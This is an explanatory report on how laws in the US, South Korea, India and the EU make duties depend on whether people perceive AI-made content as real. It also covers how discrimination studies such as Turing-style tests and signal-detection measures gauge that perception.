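# Measuring whether people can tell AI output from human work, as a trigger for legal duties

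## What does it mean for a law to depend on whether people can tell?

Legislatures in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate the pictures, recordings and text that AI systems produce. Some rules cover anything an AI system has made, while others apply only when the output looks or sounds real to a person. Under the second kind, a publisher, and then perhaps a regulator or a court, has to decide whether the output seems real, and to whom. Researchers have run many experiments on whether people can tell AI output from human-made or authentic material, but these experiments overlap with the laws less than one would expect.

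Many such laws already exist. Rosenfeld and Chamusco (2026), in *As Digital Replicas Improve, Legal Issues Grow*, cite a count of 47 US states that have passed legislation on deepfakes (roughly, AI-made imitations of real people or events) since 2019, with 82% of those laws dating from 2024 and 2025. The transparency duties of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, took effect on 2 August 2026. A breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

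### What sets a duty off

A *legal trigger* is the fact someone must establish before a legal duty, ban or penalty applies. Suppose an AI system produces what looks like a photograph of a real town's main square under two metres of water, though no such flood ever happened. Suppose also that the town charges a fee for every picture on a billboard. The trigger is the picture's presence on a billboard, so the advertiser owes the fee once the flood picture goes up, regardless of what made the picture or how convincing it is.

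An *origin trigger* depends on how content was made, not on what it looks like. An example is "Anyone who publishes an AI-generated image must label it." Under this rule, the publisher of the flood picture would have to label it even if the water were purple and the picture obviously fake.

A *perceptual trigger* depends on how content appears to a person. For example, a law might say: "Anyone who publishes an AI-generated image that a viewer would take for a real photograph must label it." Under this rule, the realistic version needs a label but the purple one doesn't. Honest people could disagree about versions in between, such as one with a slightly wrong reflection or a garbled shop sign.

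The two triggers require different evidence. To establish origin, an investigator examines the software, the file's metadata or the maker's own account. That can be hard if the maker lies, but the file's origin doesn't change. To establish appearance, the investigator has to study viewers, whose ability to tell can change even when the picture doesn't. A flaw that everyone recognizes as a sign of AI one year may escape most people in another, or the reverse.

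Real statutes mix the two kinds of trigger. The European Commission's *Article 50* page, which gives the AI Act's transparency rules as they stood in July 2026, has several of each. Companies that provide generative systems must add machine-readable marks that make the output detectable as artificial. This duty has an origin trigger because, apart from some exceptions such as standard editing, it applies however crude the output looks. Those who use a system to make a deep fake must disclose the fact, and whether something counts as a deep fake depends partly on how it appears to people. The definition also requires that AI generated or manipulated the content, so a forger who paints the flood by hand owes no disclosure under this article, however many people the painting fools. The perceptual part of the deep-fake rule therefore narrows an origin trigger, and removing it would broaden the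 duty.

### Who made it, and did it happen?

The question "Can people tell?" leaves out what they are trying to tell. One possibility is authorship, meaning whether a human or an AI made something. Another is authenticity, meaning whether an event really happened or a person is really who they appear to be.

Whether a human or an AI made something is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Suppose a retoucher uses ordinary editing software to fake a photograph of a politician with a man she has never met. Now suppose a newspaper gives a language model the official record of a council vote, and the model writes an accurate report. A reader who correctly identified who or what made each, and who trusted human work and distrusted AI work for that reason, would believe the fake photograph and reject the accurate report.

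Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that readers can't infer anything about a work's accuracy from whether it is synthetic, and they warn against labels that invite this inference. David Rand, a professor of management science and brain and cognitive sciences, made much the same point to MIT Sloan, saying that plenty of AI content isn't misleading and that people also produce plenty of misleading content without AI.

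People do draw the inference, though. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated images, some with a warning label and some without. In the first of two experiments, a label that disclosed only the use of AI modestly lowered belief in the post's claim, by 0.14 standard deviations. Every image in these experiments was misleading, so the extra doubt was justified. The evidence that labels can also cause unjustified doubt comes mostly from text. Wittenberg and colleagues cite an experiment on news headlines in which an AI label lowered perceived accuracy for true and false stories alike, because readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) lists several experiments that found the same pattern when identical texts carried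 different labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels on AI images made participants more sceptical of true claims that came with those images, and more receptive to false claims that came with unlabelled, human-made ones.

Lawmakers also treat the two questions as one. Recital 133 of the AI Act, part of the preamble that gives the reasons for the law, describes synthetic content as "increasingly hard for humans to distinguish from human-generated and authentic content". This wording treats human-generated content and authentic content as one category, but the pasted politician is human-generated and inauthentic.

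Under the more careful operative definition, a deep fake must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and it must be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". This is mainly the authenticity question. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts, define content as authentic if it is genuinely what it purports to be in its source or the process of its creation, and truthful if its factual content is correct. On this reading, the word "authentic" also covers some of the authorship question. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a video in which a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulates the staff on the year's results. Even if the results are right and the congratulations sincere, the video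 gives the false impression that the executive stood in front of a camera and spoke.

One of the Commission's examples of content that falls outside the definition is an AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. It is not a deep fake because nobody will think the scene is authentic, even though a viewer may have no idea whether an illustrator or an AI system made the image.

This matters because most experiments test whether people can judge authorship, while most statutes with a perceptual trigger are about authenticity. In a *discrimination study*, people judge whether items are AI-made and researchers score their answers against the truth. Authorship suits this design because the researchers always know which items came out of a generator. Authenticity is harder to test because viewers can draw on what they know about the world. A resident of the town in the flood picture can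 look out of the window, see dry streets and conclude that the picture is false without noticing any flaw in it.

Suppose a researcher mixes unaltered news photographs with AI pictures of events that never happened. The pictures taken by a camera are then exactly the ones that show real events, so a result about whether people can tell how a picture was made is a fair guide to whether they can tell if the event happened, and vice versa, at least for viewers who have only the picture to go on. With paintings, poems or songs by no one in particular, there may be no event or person to be wrong about, so an experiment on them bears only on authorship.

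### Turing's game

The idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

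Turing meant the imitation game as a way to approach a question about thinking, and he did not propose a rule for regulating machines in his paper. The paper's best-known number comes from his forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later readers have often treated that as a pass mark, which is odd because if a machine just met it, interrogators could still identify the machine seven times in ten.

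The game has lost many of its admirers as a test of minds. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, reports that the speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the paper's 75th anniversary largely agreed that the game had never meant much. Ball explains this by saying that people see minds everywhere. Some users took Eliza, a crude chatbot from 1966, for a human being. That is a serious objection to a test of whether a machine thinks, but a much weaker one to a law on deception, because lawmakers are worried about how easily people are fooled. The game fits such a law badly for a different reason, which is that the interrogator knows a machine may be present and can question it for five minutes, whereas someone scrolling past the flood picture has had no warning and looks at it for perhaps a second.

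### What guessing looks like

Suppose a researcher shows someone 100 pictures, 50 from an AI system and 50 from cameras, and the person tosses a coin for each answer. On average, they will get 50 right. This is the *chance level*, the score expected from guessing, and experimenters who report that people "cannot tell" usually mean that scores were close to it. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites accuracies of about 58% for AI art and about 62% for photorealistic images, from work published in 2024 and 2025. Mukherjee and Chang expect that today's viewers would do worse with images from newer generators.

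The 50% figure applies when half the pictures come from AI. If only 10 of the 100 did, someone who answered "camera" every time would score 90 without looking at any of them. Luck also matters in short tests. With 20 pictures in an even mix, about one in four people who guess at random will get 12 or more right. The percentage of correct answers also depends on both how well someone can distinguish the two kinds and how much they lean towards one answer, so researchers also use measures that separate the two.

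Even when viewers do no better than chance, a picture may not meet the wording of a law. A viewer who is guessing is unsure, which is different from being deceived. If everyone guessed, about half would call the flood picture real. The AI Act's definition contains no percentage, so it leaves open whether half is enough for a picture to "falsely appear to a person" to be authentic.

### One picture, one system, or AI in general

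A trigger also needs to specify what is being judged. The deep-fake rule applies to a single item, and the European Commission reads it as requiring that item to be judged in its setting. That means considering the likely audience, what those people expect and where they will encounter the content. A high degree of photorealism is not decisive. The flood picture could therefore be a deep fake in a news feed but not in the background of a disaster film. The natural way to get evidence is to show the picture, in the relevant setting, to people like those who will see it.

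Other duties apply to a system. Under the AI Act, a company that provides a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Testing whether it is obvious takes a sample of conversations, since one reply is not enough. The result depends heavily on who picks the sample, because choosing the most convincing outputs will make the system look more human than it is in ordinary use.

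A finding about individual works does not carry over to a system's output as a whole, or the reverse. An image generator that fools most viewers most of the time will still sometimes produce a hand with six fingers, and a mediocre one will occasionally produce a flawless picture. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar mismatch in intellectual property law, where courts compare one work with another although the question may concern everything a generator tends to produce. They propose converting each work into a list of numbers that represents its content, measuring how far the AI group as a whole lies from the human group, and then shuffling the works between the groups many times to see how often a gap that large arises by chance. With as few as 5 to 10 images per group, they could often separate AI art from human art in a collection on which human judges had achieved about 58% accuracy.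 A system's output can therefore be statistically distinguishable as a group even when people struggle to classify the individual pictures. But a perceptual trigger depends on what people can tell, and a computer's success at the task does not show that any viewer would notice the difference.

The broadest claims concern the technology as a whole. Turing's question was this broad, since he said explicitly that he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones that existed then. Recital 133 of the AI Act is also about AI systems in general. It states that people find synthetic content increasingly hard to distinguish, and no regulator has to prove this again for a particular file. The Act uses this claim as a reason for the marking duty, which is triggered by the content's origin. A general finding about human perception can thus support a law that doesn't depend on anyone's perception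 in a particular case, and a provider must mark its pictures even if they fool no one.

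## Which laws already turn on what a person perceives?

American, South Korean, Indian and European law now contain perceptual triggers. Most of these triggers use the word "indistinguishable" or something close to it, but they differ on the *reference observer*, the kind of person whose perception the law treats as decisive, and on what this person has to get wrong before a duty or penalty follows.

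### An American definition from 2003

The oldest of these triggers is more than twenty years old and comes from the US federal law against sexual images of children, which the statute calls child pornography. The amendment notes to section 2256 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions for chapter*, show how the wording changed. From 1996 the ban covered any visual depiction that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The words "appears to be" extended the ban to pictures made without any child.

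On 16 April 2002, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that the ban on child pornography violated the Constitution insofar as it covered pictures made without a real child. *Child Pornography* (Cohen, 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how members of both chambers of Congress responded with bills to keep a ban on at least some of these pictures. The House passed one ten weeks after the ruling, but a different bill became law on 30 April 2003.

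The 2003 statute replaced "appears to be" with "is indistinguishable from" and confined this part of the ban to digital, computer and computer-generated images. It defined "indistinguishable" as "virtually indistinguishable", meaning that "an ordinary person viewing the depiction would conclude" that it shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, however lifelike they are. Congress also deleted a clause on material advertised or described in a way that gave the impression of a real minor, so a seller's claims about a picture are no longer enough.

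This is an unusual meaning of "indistinguishable." Normally, two things are indistinguishable if a person who has both in front of them can't tell which is which. The statutory test involves only one image and, read literally, requires that an ordinary person would conclude it shows a real child. A viewer who is unsure has failed to distinguish the image but hasn't reached that conclusion. An experiment that matched the definition would count how many viewers take the image for real, and a finding that viewers were merely guessing would not be enough.

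An earlier version of the bill used the phrase differently. According to the Senate's report on that version, the definition of "identifiable minor" would have included images "virtually indistinguishable" from actual children, but the bill also provided an absolute defence for any image made without them (U.S. Senate, 2003). A defendant who proved that no child had taken part would have escaped conviction even if everyone who saw the image believed it showed a real child.

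### Forged intimate images

The U.S. Congress used the word "indistinguishable" again in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image made with software, machine learning, AI or any other technological means, including by altering a real picture. To a reasonable person who views it as a whole, the image must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

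This definition doesn't require AI. Someone who fakes a picture with ordinary editing software can commit the offence, but the European deep-fake rule wouldn't apply to them. The words "as a whole" presumably mean that one badly drawn finger in an otherwise convincing image is no defence. But the Act doesn't define "indistinguishable", so it is less clear than the 2003 statute on whether a reasonable person must believe the image is real or only be unable to rule that out.

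The two standards also use different observers, an "ordinary" person and a "reasonable" person. "Ordinary" sounds like a description of how people in fact behave, while "reasonable", in legal usage, often implies how careful a person ought to be. Suppose most people glance at an image and believe it, but anyone who looked with moderate care would see that the head doesn't fit the neck. An ordinary person might conclude that the image is real, while a reasonable person might not. It is unclear whether Congress intended any such difference. A survey of viewers would give more direct evidence about the ordinary person than about the reasonable person.

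The appearance of the image is only one element of the crime. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person did not consent to publication, that they had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher caused or intended harm by publishing it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Publishing an authentic intimate image carries the same maximums under a parallel offence. Threatening to publish a forged image of an adult, however, carries up to 18 months, compared with two years for an authentic one.

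The Act's best-known duty, on its wording, doesn't seem to depend on perception. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The section that creates this duty refers to an "intimate visual depiction" and never uses the term "digital forgery", so it doesn't repeat the reasonable-person test, which makes the prison sentence for a forgery depend on how convincing the forgery is. A platform might still argue that a crude fake isn't an intimate depiction of the person, but it has little reason to, because the Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith even if the material turns out to be lawful.

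### South Korea: difficult to distinguish

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers much more than intimate images. It passed into law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act's perceptual trigger, Article 31(3), covers AI-made sound, pictures, video and similar output that is "difficult to distinguish from reality", according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim.

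"Difficult" is a lower standard than "indistinguishable". A viewer who correctly identifies a video as AI-made after studying it for a minute and replaying it twice has distinguished it, but with difficulty. Experiments in which people do somewhat better than guessing could therefore support a finding under the Korean wording but count against one under a strict reading of the American wording.

Korean law requires a label on generative AI output in general, and how easily people can distinguish the output from reality affects only how conspicuous the label must be. Under Article 31(2), according to Shin & Kim, a company can use either a label that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark, but if it uses the mark, it must tell users about it at least once in text or speech. If the output is difficult to distinguish from reality, a machine-readable mark is not enough. A realistic video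 needs a label that is visible throughout, such as a logo in the corner, while for audio a short statement at the start is enough.

Accounts of the Korean guidelines differ slightly on how strict this is. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* describes human-recognizable labels on such content as mandatory without exception. Shin & Kim report a concession for artistic and creative works, whose makers can place the notice where it won't disturb the audience. The two accounts are compatible if makers must still give notice and the concession affects only how they do it.

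The duty falls on companies that offer AI products or services to users. Shin & Kim give the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The YouTuber counts as a user and has no duties under the Act, and neither does a film producer who uses AI-generated effects. Some of the most convincing fakes will therefore reach the public through people the Act does not bind, though the company that supplied the tool should already have labelled the output.

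Neither Shin & Kim nor the Asia Business Daily, in describing the guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT, says who has to find the output difficult to distinguish. The US International Trade Administration's advice to exporters paraphrases the trigger as covering output that "could be difficult to distinguish from reality", also without naming an observer. The decree that implements the Act directs companies to consider their main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances when deciding how to present the notice. One could infer that these users' perception should also determine whether a notice is necessary, but a company with both teenage and elderly users would still have to decide whose difficulty counts.

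### India: likely to be perceived

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) on 10 February 2026. They took effect on 20 February, four weeks after South Korea's rules. They define "synthetically generated information" as audio and visual material that someone has artificially or algorithmically created or altered using a computer. As in the American Act on intimate images, the technology need not be AI.

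Rule 2(1)(wa) covers material only if it appears "real, authentic or true" and shows a person or event in a way that "is, or is likely to be perceived as indistinguishable" from the real thing. The second condition seems to offer two ways to qualify, but the rule doesn't explain how something could be indistinguishable apart from anybody's perception of it. The rule also doesn't name a reference observer. The ministry's FAQ, as quoted by ThePrint, doesn't help identify one, because it shortens the phrase to "likely to be indistinguishable" and drops the reference to perception.

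Some material falls outside the category even if it looks completely real. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology excluded routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, that doesn't materially change the meaning of the original. It exempted good-faith work on documents, presentations, teaching materials and research, including hypothetical or illustrative content, unless the work produces a false document or electronic record. The ministry also exempted changes made solely to improve things like accessibility, translation or searchability.

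A company whose service can generate such material must label it prominently, with a spoken disclosure at the start of any audio. The company must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mark, where technically feasible, and must not let users remove it. Large social media platforms must separately ask users, before each upload, whether the material is synthetically generated. They must then use technical measures to check the answer, and display a label if either the answer or the check shows that the material qualifies. A detector that looks for traces of a generator can provide evidence of how a file was made. To apply the other half of the definition, the platform also needs some way to predict whether people will take the material for real.

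The rules contain a second perceptual threshold with heavier consequences. Services that can generate synthetic material must take reasonable technical measures to keep users from making or sharing certain kinds of it, including material that falsely portrays a real person or event "in a manner that is likely to deceive". A realistic but invented street scene in an advertisement would probably need only a label. The picture of a flooded town square would risk falling under the ban if someone tried to pass it off as news. As with the labelling threshold, the rule includes the word "likely" but does not specify how many people must be deceived, or which people.

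### The European test for deep fakes

The European Union's deep-fake rule has much more official guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* dates the European Commission's draft guidelines to 8 May 2026. The Commission issued the final version on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty began to apply. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that the content is artificial. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark doesn't count. A professional YouTuber who would have no duties in South Korea may well have this one in Europe.

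The European Commission divides the definition in Article 3(60) into four criteria. The content must (i) resemble (ii) existing (iii) persons, objects, places, entities or events, and (iv) "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Resemblance means a high level of similarity, which the person using the system should assess by comparing the content with its subject, feature by feature. The third criterion is very wide, since "entities" includes animals and "objects" can be anything from buildings to consumer goods.

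The second criterion calls for an "existing" subject, but the European Commission considers it sufficient that the subject resembles someone or something that could plausibly exist or could have existed. A photorealistic portrait of a woman who has never lived can therefore meet it. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying unaided remain outside the rule. The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, a trade association's summary for its members, lists "plausibly existing subjects" among the ways in which the final guidelines expanded the draft. On this reading, almost any realistic picture meets the first three criteria, so separating deep fakes from other AI images depends mostly on the fourth, which concerns perception.

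The European Commission treats false appearance as an objective matter, so the publisher's intentions are irrelevant. An advertiser who never meant to mislead anyone owes the same disclosure as one who did. Audience expectations do matter, so an AI-generated background in a film is unlikely to count as a deep fake, but a fully AI-generated actor probably will. Advertisers can place a real car in front of an AI landscape if the result doesn't mislead people about the car, but an AI image that makes a product look better than it does in real life can be a deep fake. The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, where the disclosure must not spoil the work.

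The guidelines are also unusually specific about whose perception counts. The definition refers only to "a person", but the European Commission rejects testing this against a hypothetical average viewer and tells publishers to consider the whole range of people they can reasonably expect to reach. Content may count as a deep fake if it would falsely appear authentic to part of that audience, such as children, elderly people or those with little knowledge of AI. Suppose 1,000 people see a video, and 900 immediately recognize it as artificial, but the other 100, mostly over 75, do not. The video may still be a deep fake, even though the average viewer isn't fooled. An experiment that reported only average accuracy would miss the people who matter most under this rule.

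Publishers don't have to consider everyone who might eventually see a copy. A company that puts a video in its staff newsletter can consider only how its staff would perceive it, even though an employee might later post the video publicly.

### Chatbots that might pass for people

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, given the circumstances, to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This duty applies by default, whereas the duty for deep fakes begins when people would be fooled.

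This difference matters most when people are unsure. If users of a help-desk chat can't decide whether they are writing to a person or a program, the AI is not obvious, and the provider must tell them. A study in which everyone guessed would therefore be enough to decide the chatbot case, but not the deep-fake case.

The two provisions also use different reference observers. The European Commission derives the chatbot standard from the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider first identifies the system's likely users, including people it wasn't aimed at but who can foreseeably reach it. It then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that group would be. The expected level is lower if the group includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and can be higher if only professionals have access. In the final guidelines, the Commission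 explicitly contrasts this test with the one for deep fakes, which does not use an average person.

The two tests may be closer in practice than this suggests. The European Commission would limit the exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains for the average person. It adds that a provider can't rely on the exception if the general public has access to the system and includes vulnerable people for whom the AI is less obvious. A minority can therefore decide the outcome, even though the test refers to the average person. The Commission also warns that knowing chatbots exist is not the same as recognizing one.

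Its examples show that the exception is narrow. The exception covers coding assistants that only professional developers can use, and AI characters in a single-player video game whose nature is clear to every player. It does not cover a help-desk chatbot whose replies customers may take for human ones, or a robotic pet that looks and behaves very much like the animal. This trigger is the closest of these to Turing's game, because the person is in a live exchange and the issue is whether the other party is human.

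### The rules compared

| Rule and date | What triggers it | Reference observer | Media | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 18 U.S.C. 2256(8)(B) and (11); enacted 30 April 2003 | "Virtually indistinguishable" from a depiction of an actual minor | An ordinary person | Digital and computer images, excluding drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings | The image counts as child pornography |
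| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act; enacted 19 May 2025 | "Indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person | A reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole | Intimate visual depictions | Up to two years in prison for publishing, or three if the person is a minor, where the other elements hold |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Art. 31(3); in force 22 January 2026 | "Difficult to distinguish from reality" | None named by Shin & Kim | Outputs such as audio, images and video | A notice or label that users can clearly recognize |
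| India, rule 2(1)(wa); in force 20 February 2026 | Appears real, and "is, or is likely to be perceived as indistinguishable" from a person or event | None named | Audio, images and video | Prominent label and embedded metadata; user declarations on large platforms |
| EU, AI Act, Arts. 3(60) and 50(4); applies from 2 August 2026 | "Would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" | "A person"; in the guidelines, the foreseeable audience, including its more easily deceived members | Images, audio and video | The professional user must disclose that the content is artificial |
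| EU, AI Act, Art. 50(1); applies from 2 August 2026 | Not obvious that the other party is AI | A reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person; in the guidelines, an average member of the audience | Direct interaction, including text and speech | The provider must design the system to inform people |

None of the American, Indian or European provisions in the table specifies an experiment, a minimum number of viewers or a percentage, and Shin & Kim mention none of these in the Korean rules. The rules instead use words such as "virtually", "likely", "difficult" and "almost no doubt". "Virtually indistinguishable" can't require perfection, and "almost no doubt" must mean that far more than half of users would recognize the AI. But if a company ran a careful study and found that 35% of viewers took its video for real, it couldn't tell from any of these texts whether the video met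 the legal standard.

Almost none of the triggers in the table cover text, the medium with the most discrimination studies. The American provisions apply only to visual material, so they don't cover a cloned voice on its own. India's definition covers only audio and visual material. The European definition of a deep fake covers only images, audio and video, and summaries of the Korean trigger list the same three media. The AI Act does require disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but this duty has an origin trigger, so it applies whether the text reads like a person's work or a machine's. The duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

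Evidence about text is relevant to the remaining rule, the one on chatbots, because the European Commission includes writing patterns among the signs that can make an AI system more or less obvious. But most of this evidence relates only indirectly to the legal test, since people judging a finished essay can't ask it questions as they could a chatbot.

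## How is the ability to tell measured?

The percentage of correct answers in a discrimination study depends not only on how well people can tell AI output from human work, but also on the question they were asked, how ready they were to answer "AI", and which items the researchers chose. Two groups can both be right 65% of the time even though AI items fool nearly twice as many people in one group as in the other.

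### What the participants do

The most common task presents one item at a time. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), for example, participants looked at a single face and chose between "REAL" and "AI". This is quick, and it gives separate results for AI items and real ones. Its weakness is that people differ in how much suspicion they need before they answer "AI", so two viewers with the same slight doubt about a picture may give different answers.

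*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and found this format more often than any other. Some of the studies also let people answer "I don't know". Without that option, an answer of "real" may be a firm belief or a guess. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could identify AI teammates. It reported the "Not sure" answers but counted them as neither "AI" nor "Human" when calculating how well people could tell. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but a law against deception would have to classify the people who gave those answers, presumably as not deceived.

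In a *forced choice*, the participant gets one AI item and one human or authentic item and must pick the AI one. Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Synthetic?*, gave 36 observers this task with real and AI-generated clips. The observers reliably identified the synthetic clips, though they did worst with sound alone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a guide to the statistics of such experiments, explain that the method is attractive because participants only have to compare the two items, so it doesn't matter how suspicious they are in general.

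Forced choice is a good way to find out whether people can perceive any difference at all. It doesn't reflect ordinary viewing well, because nobody who sees a fake picture of a flooded square gets a real photograph of the same flood to compare it with. It also doesn't match the 2003 American definition, which depends on what an ordinary person would conclude from one image.

A third task replaces the two answers with a scale. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) describes an experiment where people rated how likely each social media post was to be AI-generated. Researchers can convert such ratings into yes-or-no answers using different cutoffs. On a six-point scale, they might first count only a 6 as "AI", then a 5 or a 6, and so on, which shows how the same people would have scored if they had been more or less cautious. Plotting the results gives a curve, and the area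 under it equals the share of pairs that people should get right in a forced choice. Ratings also distinguish a viewer who is certain that a picture is real from one who barely leans that way, which matters if a statute requires a viewer to reach a conclusion.

Testing whether people can tell a chatbot from a person requires a live conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator chat with a person and an AI system on a split screen, with both trying to pass as the human. The interrogator sent the first message in each chat. After five minutes, the interrogator said which was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games, then ran a replication with 15-minute conversations. They also included Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, which interrogators took for the human in 23% of games.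 If Eliza had done as well as the modern systems, a score near 50% might only have meant that the interrogators weren't trying.

Many earlier experiments used a two-party version, in which the interrogator has one conversation and then answers the question "Was that a person?" Jones and Bergen prefer three parties because the interrogator can compare the machine with a human and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. In their view, a system that does well in the two-party version is easy to mistake for a human, while a system that is chosen as the human half the time in the three-party version is indistinguishable from a human. But a customer on a help-desk page has only one chat window, so the two-party version is closer to the situation the European chatbot rule covers.

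Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to play a particular character. Strictly speaking, they could tell the model and the human apart, because they would have picked the model only about half the time if they had perceived no difference. They noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A lawmaker worried about deception has more reason for alarm at 73% than at 50%, even though "indistinguishable" describes 50% better.

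None of these tasks is much like scrolling through a news feed, because participants know that some of what they see may be artificial. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2025) imitated a feed in an experiment with 1,276 people. It criticizes earlier studies for using forced choices, instant feedback and unlimited time, and for telling participants what percentage of the items would be synthetic. Its participants still had to classify each item, which few people do while browsing. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports 54% accuracy on portraits, from participants who needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance. It predicts lower scores at scrolling speed, when people look at an image for a fraction of a second and don't suspect it is artificial.

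Some researchers show people manipulated videos without warning them, then ask a neutral question, such as whether they noticed anything. In studies of this kind that Somoray and colleagues describe, detection rates ranged from 0% to 83.5%, partly because some of the fakes were much cruder than others. This method is the closest of these to ordinary viewing, but the answers are hard to interpret. A viewer who mentions nothing may have believed the video, or may have had a doubt that didn't seem worth mentioning. The method is also expensive, because the question puts people on guard and researchers can't ask it of the same person many times.

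### Hits, false alarms and d′

For single items, researchers start with the *hit rate* (H), the share of AI items that people call AI, and the *false-alarm rate* (F), the share of human or authentic items that people call AI. The *share fooled* is the share of AI items that people call human or authentic, which equals one minus the hit rate.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe the usual model of how people produce hit and false-alarm rates. Each item gives the viewer an impression of artificiality. AI items give a stronger impression on average, but a heavily retouched wedding photograph may seem more artificial than a good AI picture. The viewer answers "AI" when the impression is stronger than a personal cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

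*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how far apart the two kinds of item are in the viewer's mind. *Response bias*, written c, measures where the viewer has put the cut-off:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell the two kinds apart at all, and a higher d′ means they can do so better. People lean towards answering "AI" when c is negative and "human" or "real" when it is positive. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the meaning of c.

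Suppose two groups of people judge the same even mix of AI pictures and photographs:

| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 70% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 40% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.14 | 0.58 |
| Share fooled | 30% | 55% |

Group one gets 70% of the AI pictures and 60% of the photographs right, which averages to 65%. Its z-values are 0.524 for hits and −0.253 for false alarms, so d′ is 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78. Group two gets 45% of the AI pictures and 85% of the photographs right, which also averages to 65%. Its z-values are −0.126 and −1.036, so d′ is about 0.91. Group two is slightly better at telling the two kinds of picture apart, but it mistakes AI pictures for photographs far more often because it needs a much stronger impression that a picture is AI-made before it answers "AI".

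If a statute's test is whether content "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic", the relevant measure is the share of AI content that people mistake for authentic. Most papers report accuracy, which isn't enough to determine that share. In an even mix of AI pictures and photographs, people who are 65% accurate could be fooled by anywhere from 0% to 70% of the AI pictures. The share is 0% if they catch every AI picture but also label most of the photographs as AI, and 70% if they never label a photograph as AI.

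*As Good as a Coin Toss* reports a headline accuracy of 51.2%, but participants were right about 64.6% of the authentic items and only 38.8% of the synthetic ones. They therefore mistook about 61% of synthetic items for authentic (the share fooled) and 35.4% of authentic items for synthetic (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of about 0.09, which means participants had almost no ability to separate the two kinds, and a c of about 0.33, which shows a clear tendency to judge items authentic.

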